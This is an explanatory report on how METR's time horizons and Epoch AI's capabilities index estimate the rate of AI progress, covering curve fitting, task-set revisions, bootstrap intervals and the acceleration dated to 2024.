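# Why estimates of the rate of AI progress agree better than rankings of individual models

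## What a rate of progress is and what a model's placement is

Several organisations test AI models from many developers, score each model, and estimate how fast the best scores are rising. METR, a research non-profit, measures how well models carry out software and research work on their own. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023 in areas critical to national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

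The rates that these bodies publish are often close. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cybersecurity task that leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For software tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling every 131 days, or 4.3 months, among models released since 2023. METR could give this doubling time to within about a month, but when it used the same kind of test run to score its best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours, a factor of thirteen.

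### How METR makes a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model works. A model that succeeds usually finishes much faster than a person would.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks that a computer can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives examples across the range. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs many times faster takes eight hours.

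The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR prefers the geometric mean because some people take several times longer than others, and one slow attempt would dominate an ordinary average. Some tasks have no usable human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in the set METR introduced in January 2026 use a value supplied by an expert instead.

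The model then attempts every task, usually six to eight times, with the same instructions the people had. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance.

Last comes the curve. For each model METR fits a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

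p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the length of the task. The fit chooses h and β separately for each model, taking the pair that makes the recorded passes and fails most probable. A task from a large family of similar tasks gets less weight, so that twenty variations on one puzzle do not decide the result. When t equals h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Putting p = 0.8 into the formula and solving for t gives the second figure that METR reports:

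80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with h = 2 hours and β = 1 has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, a 50% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. With β = 0.8 the curve is flatter, and the 80% time horizon drops to 21 minutes while the 50% time horizon stays at two hours. Kwa and colleagues found that real models had 80% time horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% ones, which corresponds to β between roughly 0.8 and 1.

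The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of passing each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR examined its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It passed about a third of those tasks every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model, so the choice of tasks strongly affects h.

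The curve also has only two parameters, which limits how closely it can fit the results. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 after changing all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into passes. Although the altered record was strictly better than the real one, the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% time horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved its midpoint towards longer tasks. The 12-hour estimate therefore depends partly on how the model did on tasks that take a few minutes.

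### From time horizons to a doubling time

To get a rate, METR plots each model's time horizon against the date of its release. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so every doubling takes up the same height and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Most trends use only record-setting models, those with the highest score at their release, and AISI likewise fits its curve to the most capable models at each date. The line has the form

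log₂(h) = a + b × (release date, in months)

The slope b is the number of doublings per month, and the doubling time is 1 / b. A slope of 0.2 doublings per month means a doubling time of five months. The growth factor over a year is 2^(12 / doubling time).

| Doubling time | Slope, in doublings per month | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.14 | 3.3 times | 11 times |
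| 4.7 months | 0.21 | 5.9 times | 34 times |
| 3.6 months | 0.28 | 10 times | 102 times |

Kwa and colleagues reported that time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. AISI's February estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks is 4.7 months. The shortest doubling time, 3.6 months, comes from METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. After two years at the fastest of these rates, time horizons would be more than nine times longer than after two years at the slowest.

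AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months is for 80% time horizons, whereas METR usually quotes 50% horizons. The choice makes little difference to the rate, at least in METR's first data, where Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, point out that the time horizons are estimated without using release dates, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding and not a product of the method. They are less sure that every doubling represents the same amount of progress. When they refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. A model would therefore need much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though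 both are tenfold increases.

### Scores without human times: item response theory

METR's method requires data on how long people take to do the tasks. Item response theory, a body of statistics used in educational testing, doesn't need those times. It can be applied to an exam whose questions nobody has rated for difficulty, using only a table of which students answered which questions correctly. A question that even strong students miss must be hard, and a student who answers hard questions correctly must be strong, so abilities and difficulties are estimated together by finding the values that best reproduce the table. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty, through the same S-shaped curve that METR uses.

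The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model, is based on item response theory. Scores of this kind have no natural unit. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. A trend in the ECI is therefore measured in points per year and has no doubling time, but the index lets Epoch AI combine many benchmarks in one number. It is one of four measures Epoch AI has used to examine whether progress sped up.

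METR's model is closely related to item response theory, but it uses the logarithm of the time humans need for a task as the task's difficulty and estimates only the AI model's ability. Kwa and colleagues note that in item response theory one model's score may depend on how the others performed, because every model's results affect the difficulty estimates. METR can compute each model's time horizon separately.

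### Bootstrap intervals and saturation

Any set of tasks is a sample of the tasks that METR might have written, and another sample would have given somewhat different time horizons. METR uses the bootstrap to estimate how much they would differ. It draws tasks at random from the existing set, putting each one back after drawing it, so some tasks turn up more than once and others not at all. METR does this in layers, drawing task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It refits the curve to the result and records the time horizon. After repeating this thousands of times, it discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the time horizons, and the range of the rest is a 95% bootstrap interval.

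METR's first published time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) asked readers to take that range at face value. The note's author, a coauthor of the original paper, could not tell whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Past intervals had extended about a factor of two in each direction.

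Fitting a trend line to each resample also gives an interval for the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a range of 166 to 240 days, or roughly 19% either way.

A bootstrap interval covers only the errors that the resampling simulates. METR's resampling treats the human times as exact, though they are not. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), included the uncertainty in those times, the intervals for time horizons widened by 14%, a modest increase given that they already span a factor of four or more.

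Saturation does far more damage. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher David Rein explains that a test is saturated when models score 100%, or as close as errors in the test allow. After that, their scores no longer show which is better. Time horizons are affected earlier, because estimating the task length at which a model's success drops off requires long tasks that it fails. AISI's cyber suite has six tasks of eight to 12 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process. Results like these rule out a short time horizon but not a very long one, so the interval extends much further upward but no further downward.

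The range for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, is lopsided in the same way. No task in METR's suite at that time was longer than 30 hours, so the upper end was longer than any task the model had attempted. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

### Level, gap and rank

A model's placement can be wrong in its level, its gap to another model, or its rank. The level is the score itself, such as a time horizon of four hours. The gap is the ratio of the two models' time horizons, or the difference in their points on an index such as the ECI. The rank is the model's position when all the models are ordered by score.

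Suppose that model A has a time horizon of 4 hours, B of 5 hours and C of 1 hour. If METR's professionals were slow and every task takes half as long as recorded, the true levels are 2 hours, 2.5 hours and 30 minutes. All three estimates were too high by a factor of two, but the ratios between them and their ranking were right. Suppose instead that the timing was accurate but a handful of tasks happened to suit B, and that B would score 3.5 hours without them. A then moves ahead of B, and both remain far ahead of C. The order of A and B was unreliable because the gap between them was smaller than the error specific to B.

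The slope of the trend can be used to convert a gap between two models' time horizons into months. At METR's doubling time of 4.3 months, a model with twice the time horizon of another is 4.3 months ahead. The 25% gap between B and A comes to about six weeks. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings, or sixteen months of progress.

METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than estimates of each model's level, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. The gain in certainty is small, and the January note still says it makes little sense to care whether a new model lies just below the record, 10% above it or 20% above it.

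## METR's time horizons and the task revision of January 2026

METR's first estimate of the doubling time dates from March 2025, when Kwa and colleagues found it to be seven months for 2019 to 2025. Their task set, TH1, drew on three collections: SWAA, with 66 very short tasks; HCAST, which was larger and more varied; and RE-Bench, with seven research problems in machine learning. The oldest models could do little beyond the short tasks, so the seven-month figure might have resulted from combining SWAA with the other two collections. The first version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), checked this by leaving SWAA out. On the remaining tasks, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period.

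METR also tried fitting other curves. An exponential fitted the 2019 to 2025 data much better than a straight line, and better than a hyperbola, which climbs to infinity at a finite date. METR ruled out an S-shaped curve because nothing in the data suggested a slowdown, and without a slowdown any estimate of where growth will level off is close to a guess.

During 2025 METR added new models to the same chart. By the end of the year it had scored 33 of them on TH1, and the doubling time for the whole period was 196 days, slightly shorter than the paper's 207. But TH1 had few tasks long enough to test the best models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of its tasks had taken METR's contractors eight hours or less, and only 14 were eight hours or longer.

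### What METR changed

TH1.1 replaced TH1 in January 2026. METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 from HCAST and altered 53 others, correcting the task itself, its human time or both. METR usually removed or altered a task because its instructions were confusing, its scoring had errors, or a loophole let a model pass without doing the work. The total rose from 170 to 228, and 102 of the original tasks were unchanged.

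The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals of the strongest models. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its score. But METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than in TH1, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts 80% of these estimates of task length within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at ten hours might take a person between 2.5 and 40 hours. The longest tasks in the set are more likely to be overestimated than underestimated, because errors that lengthen a task's estimate also move it up the list. This inflates the 50% time horizons of the strongest models especially. When METR reduced every task length above eight hours to eight, the time horizons of recent models fell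 by 10 to 15%.

The revision is a useful natural experiment. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models and fitted the same kind of curve as before, so any change in a model's score must come from the tasks, the testing software or chance. It left out some models because their developers had withdrawn them, and others because they had been far behind the best when they came out. It also left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

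METR published old and new scores side by side for seven models. The last two columns here give the ratio of each model's time horizon to that of the model below it.

| Model | TH1, minutes | TH1.1, minutes | Change | Ratio to next model, TH1 | Ratio to next model, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
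| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 6.6 | 17 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 1.6 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | | |

Six of the seven new scores fall within the old 95% intervals. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new score of 3.6 minutes is just below the old interval's lower bound of 4.0. All these figures predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' scores by up to 20%.

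### Why the slope rose after 2023

The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time did fall by about 20%, but the number of doublings per month rose by 26%.

The cause is visible in the table. Old models went down and new ones went up, which tilts a line more steeply. In an ordinary least-squares fit, when one model's time horizon changes by d doublings, the effect on the slope is

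change in slope = d × (x − m) / S

Here x is the model's release date, m is the average release date of all the models in the fit, and S is the sum of the squared distances of all the release dates from m. If the score of a model older than average falls, x − m and d are both negative, so their product is positive and the line gets steeper. A rise in a newer model's score has the same effect. A given change in score affects the slope more the further the model's release date is from the average, and has no effect if the model was released exactly on the average date.

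Six of the seven models in the table set a record at release. The exception is Claude Opus 4, because o3 was already ahead of it. A line fitted to those six has a doubling time of about 172 days with the old scores and 137 with the new ones, close to METR's figures. The faster rate comes more from lower scores for models from 2023 than from higher scores for models from 2025. The two versions of GPT-4 account for nearly three quarters of the increase in slope. The November 2023 version came out a year before the average release date of the six, and its score fell by 1.24 doublings. Opus 4.5 came out 13 months after that average date, and its score rose by only 0.15 doublings.

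Overestimated task lengths inflate the newest scores most, so they could have contributed, but probably only a little. When METR capped task lengths, it found reductions of up to 15%. Lowering the scores of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by that much lengthens the six-model doubling time from 137 days to 141.

The change from 165 to 131 days is harder to attribute to chance than the TH1 interval suggests. The new figure is just inside that interval, which ran from 129 to 211 days. But the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, as METR points out, and TH1.1 kept most of the old ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of enlarging the set without rigid selection rules.

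### Why the long-run figure stayed at 196 days

| Models included | TH1 doubling time, days | TH1.1 doubling time, days |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5, with TH1 scores for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

Over the whole period, the two task sets give practically the same doubling time. Part of this agreement comes from shared scores, because METR had no new scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used their TH1 scores in both fits. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the rate doesn't depend on the choice of tasks than it would be if the fits shared no scores.

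The size of that part depends on how strongly those three models constrain the slope of the line. Adding them to the six record-setting models above moves the average release date back to about the end of May 2023. The three make up a third of the models but contribute 62% of S. The two versions of GPT-4 are now near the middle of the date range, where a lower score hardly changes the slope. The November version is slightly newer than average, so its lower score slightly flattens the line. With all nine models, the same score changes that took 35 days off the six-model doubling time would take only about five days off a doubling time of 196 days.

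If METR had been able to rescore the three oldest models and their time horizons had halved, as GPT-4's roughly did, the whole-period doubling time would have dropped to about 174 days. The horizons might have changed much less, though, because scores for such weak models depend almost entirely on the short SWAA tasks, and TH1.1 still has all 66 of them. The revision therefore seems to have barely tested the long-run rate. Even with those three models' scores unchanged, the points fit a straight line slightly less well than before.

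The shorter windows are a better test, and the doubling time fell by about a fifth in both. The fit since 2024 excludes the 2023 versions of GPT-4, but it includes GPT-4o, released in May 2024, whose estimated time horizon also fell, from about nine minutes to five.

The starting date affects the estimated doubling time more than the task set does. On TH1 alone, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 109. A published METR doubling time is therefore hard to interpret without its date range, and two figures can differ by almost half even if they use the same time horizon for each model.

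### Gaps changed, but the order held

All seven models in METR's table ranked in the same order on TH1 and TH1.1, but the gaps between them changed a lot. On TH1, Opus 4.5 had 2.1 times the time horizon of GPT-5, a lead of nearly six months at that version's post-2023 rate of progress. On TH1.1, the ratio was 1.5 and the lead was two and a half months at the new version's rate. The two versions of GPT-4 had clearly different time horizons on TH1 and almost equal ones on TH1.1.

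The unchanged order of the 21 pairs is weaker evidence than it appears, because the models in most pairs were too far apart to swap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, would have stayed ahead of GPT-4 under any plausible revision. The TH1 ranking was crowded between 75 and 138 minutes, a range that held seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, o3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Only three of the seven have a new score in the table. Their gains ranged from 18% for Opus 4 to 55% for GPT-5, so GPT-5 rose by about 31% relative to Opus 4. Neighbours in the group were at most 16% apart on TH1. If the other four models' scores had changed as unevenly, some of the seven would probably have swapped places.

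### Two testing systems

In the same revision, METR switched its testing software from Vivaria, which it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework developed by AISI. This software runs the model in its working environment, and the scaffold (the instructions and tools around the model) can affect how well the model does. To separate the effects of the software and the tasks, METR ran five models on the TH1 tasks with both systems, and three of those models on the TH1.1 tasks with both. The scores are in minutes.

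| Model | TH1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1 tasks, Inspect | TH1.1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1.1 tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | | |

METR attributes most of the changes in score to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and a relatively small share to the software. The results for o3 on the new tasks support this. With Vivaria, the change of tasks raised o3's score from 94 minutes to 116, and switching to Inspect then added only three minutes. On the old tasks, though, the same switch lowered its score by 17%.

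GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the TH1 tasks with Vivaria, which METR takes as reasonable evidence that its scaffold suited them. The difference in task scores was not statistically significant for the other three models, but the time horizon of one of them, Sonnet 4.5, still rose by 34%. On Vivaria, GPT-5 had been only 13% ahead of Sonnet 4.5. A statistically insignificant difference in task scores can therefore change a model's time horizon by more than the gap between two leading models.

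The five models ranked in the same order on both systems, but the gaps between them again differed. The ratio of Opus 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 fell from 2.4 to 1.6.

The software may have affected the slope more than it affected most of the scores. Four of the five models set records (GPT-5 was already ahead of Sonnet 4.5), and a line through those four has a doubling time of about 111 days with Vivaria's scores on the TH1 tasks and 101 with Inspect's. The difference of about 10 days is half as large as the drop in METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024, and most of it comes from GPT-4o, the oldest of the four. The software is only a possible contributor to the faster rate, because four points are very few and the two systems agreed closely on the new tasks.

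### The update of November 2026

METR used TH1.1 for less than a year. It scored its last model on it, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. Coverage had become patchy by then, and METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. METR says it doesn't have the capacity to test every notable release, and it gives priority to evaluations that inform assessments of risks from autonomous AI. A missing model leaves a gap in a ranking, but it affects the trend only if it would have set a record.

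In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported results for public models on a new task set, TH2. The best of these models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include more open-ended work and some tasks that would take people far longer than any in the earlier sets.

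The new doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is shorter than TH1.1's figure for models since 2023 (131 days) but longer than its figure for models since 2024 (89 days), so whether progress has sped up since January depends on which figure is used for comparison. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* interpreted the January revision as showing much the same rate, tenfold growth a year, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used a sizable fraction of computing budgets. METR's estimate had not shown this slowdown by November 2026.

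The 27-hour figure can't simply be added to the TH1.1 series, because it comes from different tasks. The January revision had already changed GPT-5's score by 55% with much less new material. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 12 hours on TH1.1. Going from 12 hours to 27 is a little over one doubling, while nine months at the new rate would produce two and a half. Someone who joined the two scores would conclude that progress had slowed sharply in a period when METR measured it as fast. The Opus 4.6 score is also imprecise, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

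The press article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's figure of 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates rather than measurements, as they already were for the long tasks in TH1.1. If those estimates are all too high by the same factor, every time horizon is too long but the doubling time is unaffected. If they are too high by a larger factor for the longest tasks, the newest models' time horizons are inflated most and the doubling time comes out too short. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring about the rate. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, also in November, METR's doubling times changed by less than 10%.

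METR also gave models tasks that a computer cannot score. One was to design an AI evaluation that METR's researchers could use, and METR staff judged the results. None of the designs was good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. There are too few tasks of this kind to give a good idea of how fast models are improving at them, so the 3.6-month figure is best read as a rate for work with checkable answers.

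## Epoch AI's index and the acceleration dated to 2024

Epoch AI builds its index, the ECI, from existing benchmark results, whereas METR has to write new tasks and find people to time on them whenever the old ones become too easy for models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the ECI's method and applies it to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Most models had been tested on only a few of the benchmarks, so the scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

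### How the index links benchmarks

The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its steepness, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the recorded scores.

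Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on a single scale. Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a steepness of 0.1, and model A scores 73% on X and 27% on Y. By the formula, A is 10 points above the difficulty of X and 10 points below that of Y, so Y is 20 points harder than X. Model B was tested only on Y and scored 50%. B is therefore 10 points more capable than A and should score about 88% on X.

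Steepness matters because benchmarks differ in how well they separate models. WeirdML, which tests machine-learning coding, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 points. A model that improves from 140 points to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

Item response theory normally uses the answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each model's total score on a benchmark because many developers publish only totals. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the answers would be the same. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model. That works fairly well on most benchmarks, but Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Such errors affect the order of similar models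 more than they affect the trend.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Its zero point is arbitrary, and doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models were 0.84 apart in the paper's units, so one of those units equals about 24 points.

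Epoch AI has also changed how it computes intervals. Ho and colleagues moved a model's capability away from its best value until the fitting error grew by 5%, and drew the error bar to that point. The bar shows how tightly the scores constrain the estimate, but has no stated probability. In September 2026, Epoch AI was using bootstrap intervals. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current Bayesian version, which starts from wide ranges of possible values and uses the scores to work out which combinations are plausible. A model's ECI is the average of its plausible values, and its 90% interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile.

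Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two, and tends to be wider the further the model is from them. In September, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.1, which scored almost the same as GPT-5, an interval 2.3 points wide. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points higher, and its interval was 6.4 points wide, equivalent to more than five months of progress at the recent rate.

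### Two lines that meet in April 2024

To look for an acceleration, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and picked out the 17 record-setting models among 149. It fitted two straight lines that had to meet, tried 5,000 possible meeting dates, and kept the date that gave the smallest squared errors. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

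Two lines with a free meeting point always fit at least as well as one. Epoch AI therefore compared the fits using AIC and BIC, two standard measures of fit that penalise extra parameters. Two lines scored better on both. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, two lines scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date from March 2023 to August 2024. Some speed-up is likely on this evidence, but its size and date are uncertain.

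Epoch AI also found an acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons, dated to October 2024.

The earlier, slower rate is less well supported. Only six of the 17 records came before the breakpoint, and four of those came in the first 14 weeks: DeepMind's Gopher, Google's GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and NVIDIA, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The interval for Megatron-Turing runs from 94 to 127 points, which is wider than the total rise in the record before April 2024. In its summary of the finding, Epoch AI advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

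Ho and colleagues avoided those models by starting in 2023, and also found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. But they had decided to count an acceleration only if the rate at least doubled, so this one narrowly missed the threshold. When they tested the detector on simulated data with steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the detector to prompt further investigation, in combination with other evidence.

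### Eight curves on four measures

A curve that fits past scores may still predict badly. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared how well eight curves predicted scores outside the data used to fit them, on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons on TH1.1, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML results.

The simplest curve was a single straight line. Another was two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. (A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.) A third was a straight line that could bend once if the data justified it. The other five curves steepened continuously, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn to a hyperbola.

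Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a series, predicted the later scores, then added the next observation and repeated. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI judged the curves mainly by the size of their errors over the six months after each cutoff, a period it had chosen in advance. It prepared the data in four ways, partly because a burst of releases can look like faster progress. One version used only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another filled in the days between records by drawing a line from each record to the next.

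The ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the three measures. These lines show a jump in level when reasoning models arrived, followed by growth two to three times as fast. Several of the steepening curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the study doesn't establish the shape of the acceleration or a precise rate.

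A single straight line best predicted results on WeirdML. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on these conditions in training. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

The three positive results are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be. The mathematics index draws on MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME competition, which the ECI also uses. All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The winning curve also depends partly on hindsight, because Epoch AI already suspected that reasoning models had changed the trend when it added separate lines for them to the list. The held-out scores tested the predictions from that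 split, but nobody could have proposed the split in early 2024.

### Reasoning models against the rest

In September, Epoch AI updated the comparison and found that the record among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for non-reasoning models. This comparison divides the models by type, whereas the two-line fit that gave 15 and 8 divided them by date. Epoch AI counted every model up to GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as non-reasoning, with seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. The two lines overlap for almost six months, during which a non-reasoning model could count as a record on its own line while scoring below the best reasoning model.

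| Analysis | Models divided by | First data | Slower rate, points per year | Faster rate, points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | date, at April 2024 | 2023 | 8.4 | 16.4 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | date, at April 2024 | December 2021 | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | type of model | March 2023 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The rates of Ho and colleagues are converted here from the paper's units.

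The separate lines help explain why the two-line fit put the break five months before the first reasoning model. In September 2024, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, a jump equal to nearly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. The two-line fit cannot show this jump because its lines have to meet. The reasoning line would meet the non-reasoning line only if extended back to early February 2024, before any reasoning model had been released, so a sudden rise in September can produce a breakpoint in spring.

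The rate of 6 points a year depends heavily on one model. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next record, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. A line through the other nine non-reasoning records, from February 2024 to February 2025, rises by 10.8 points a year. Perhaps GPT-4 was so far ahead that other developers needed a year to catch up, or perhaps non-reasoning models had begun to improve faster before reasoning models appeared. The scores are too imprecise to tell. Either way, comparing 14 points a year with 6 probably overstates how much reasoning added to the pace, because much of the difference comes from the year after GPT-4, when the record barely rose.

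### Causes, and whether the speed-up can last

Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the acceleration, since every model that raised the ECI record in the year after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But developers used more reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning, and let them use more computing power while answering, all at about the same time. Epoch AI doesn't try to separate the effects of these changes, which can't be done from dates alone.

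If reinforcement learning was the main cause, the speed-up might be temporary. Developers used little of it at first, so they could increase it many times over without adding much to the total computing power. Epoch AI's notes on training put reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 at about 10% of the computing power used in pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. For xAI's Grok 4, released three months later, a slide at the launch implied 100%, though Epoch AI's own estimate was lower. Going from 10% to 100% gives ten times as much reinforcement learning for 1.8 times the total computing power. The next tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5. *METR Time Horizons* predicted on this basis that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

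The ECI showed no slowdown up to June 2026. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Adding 15.5 points a year to the record Gemini 3 Pro held in November 2025 gives a prediction of 161.7 points for the day Fable 5 came out, compared with its actual score of 162.5.

No model beat that score between June and 1 September, and by then the trend had reached about 165. But Fable 5's score was still within the 90% prediction interval, and an earlier record had lasted longer, from December 2024 to the end of March 2025. METR's November estimate gives no sign of a slowdown either.

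The simplest version of the objection, that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace, therefore looks wrong. But almost two years of fast growth cannot show how long it will continue once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget.

### Whether a point is always worth the same

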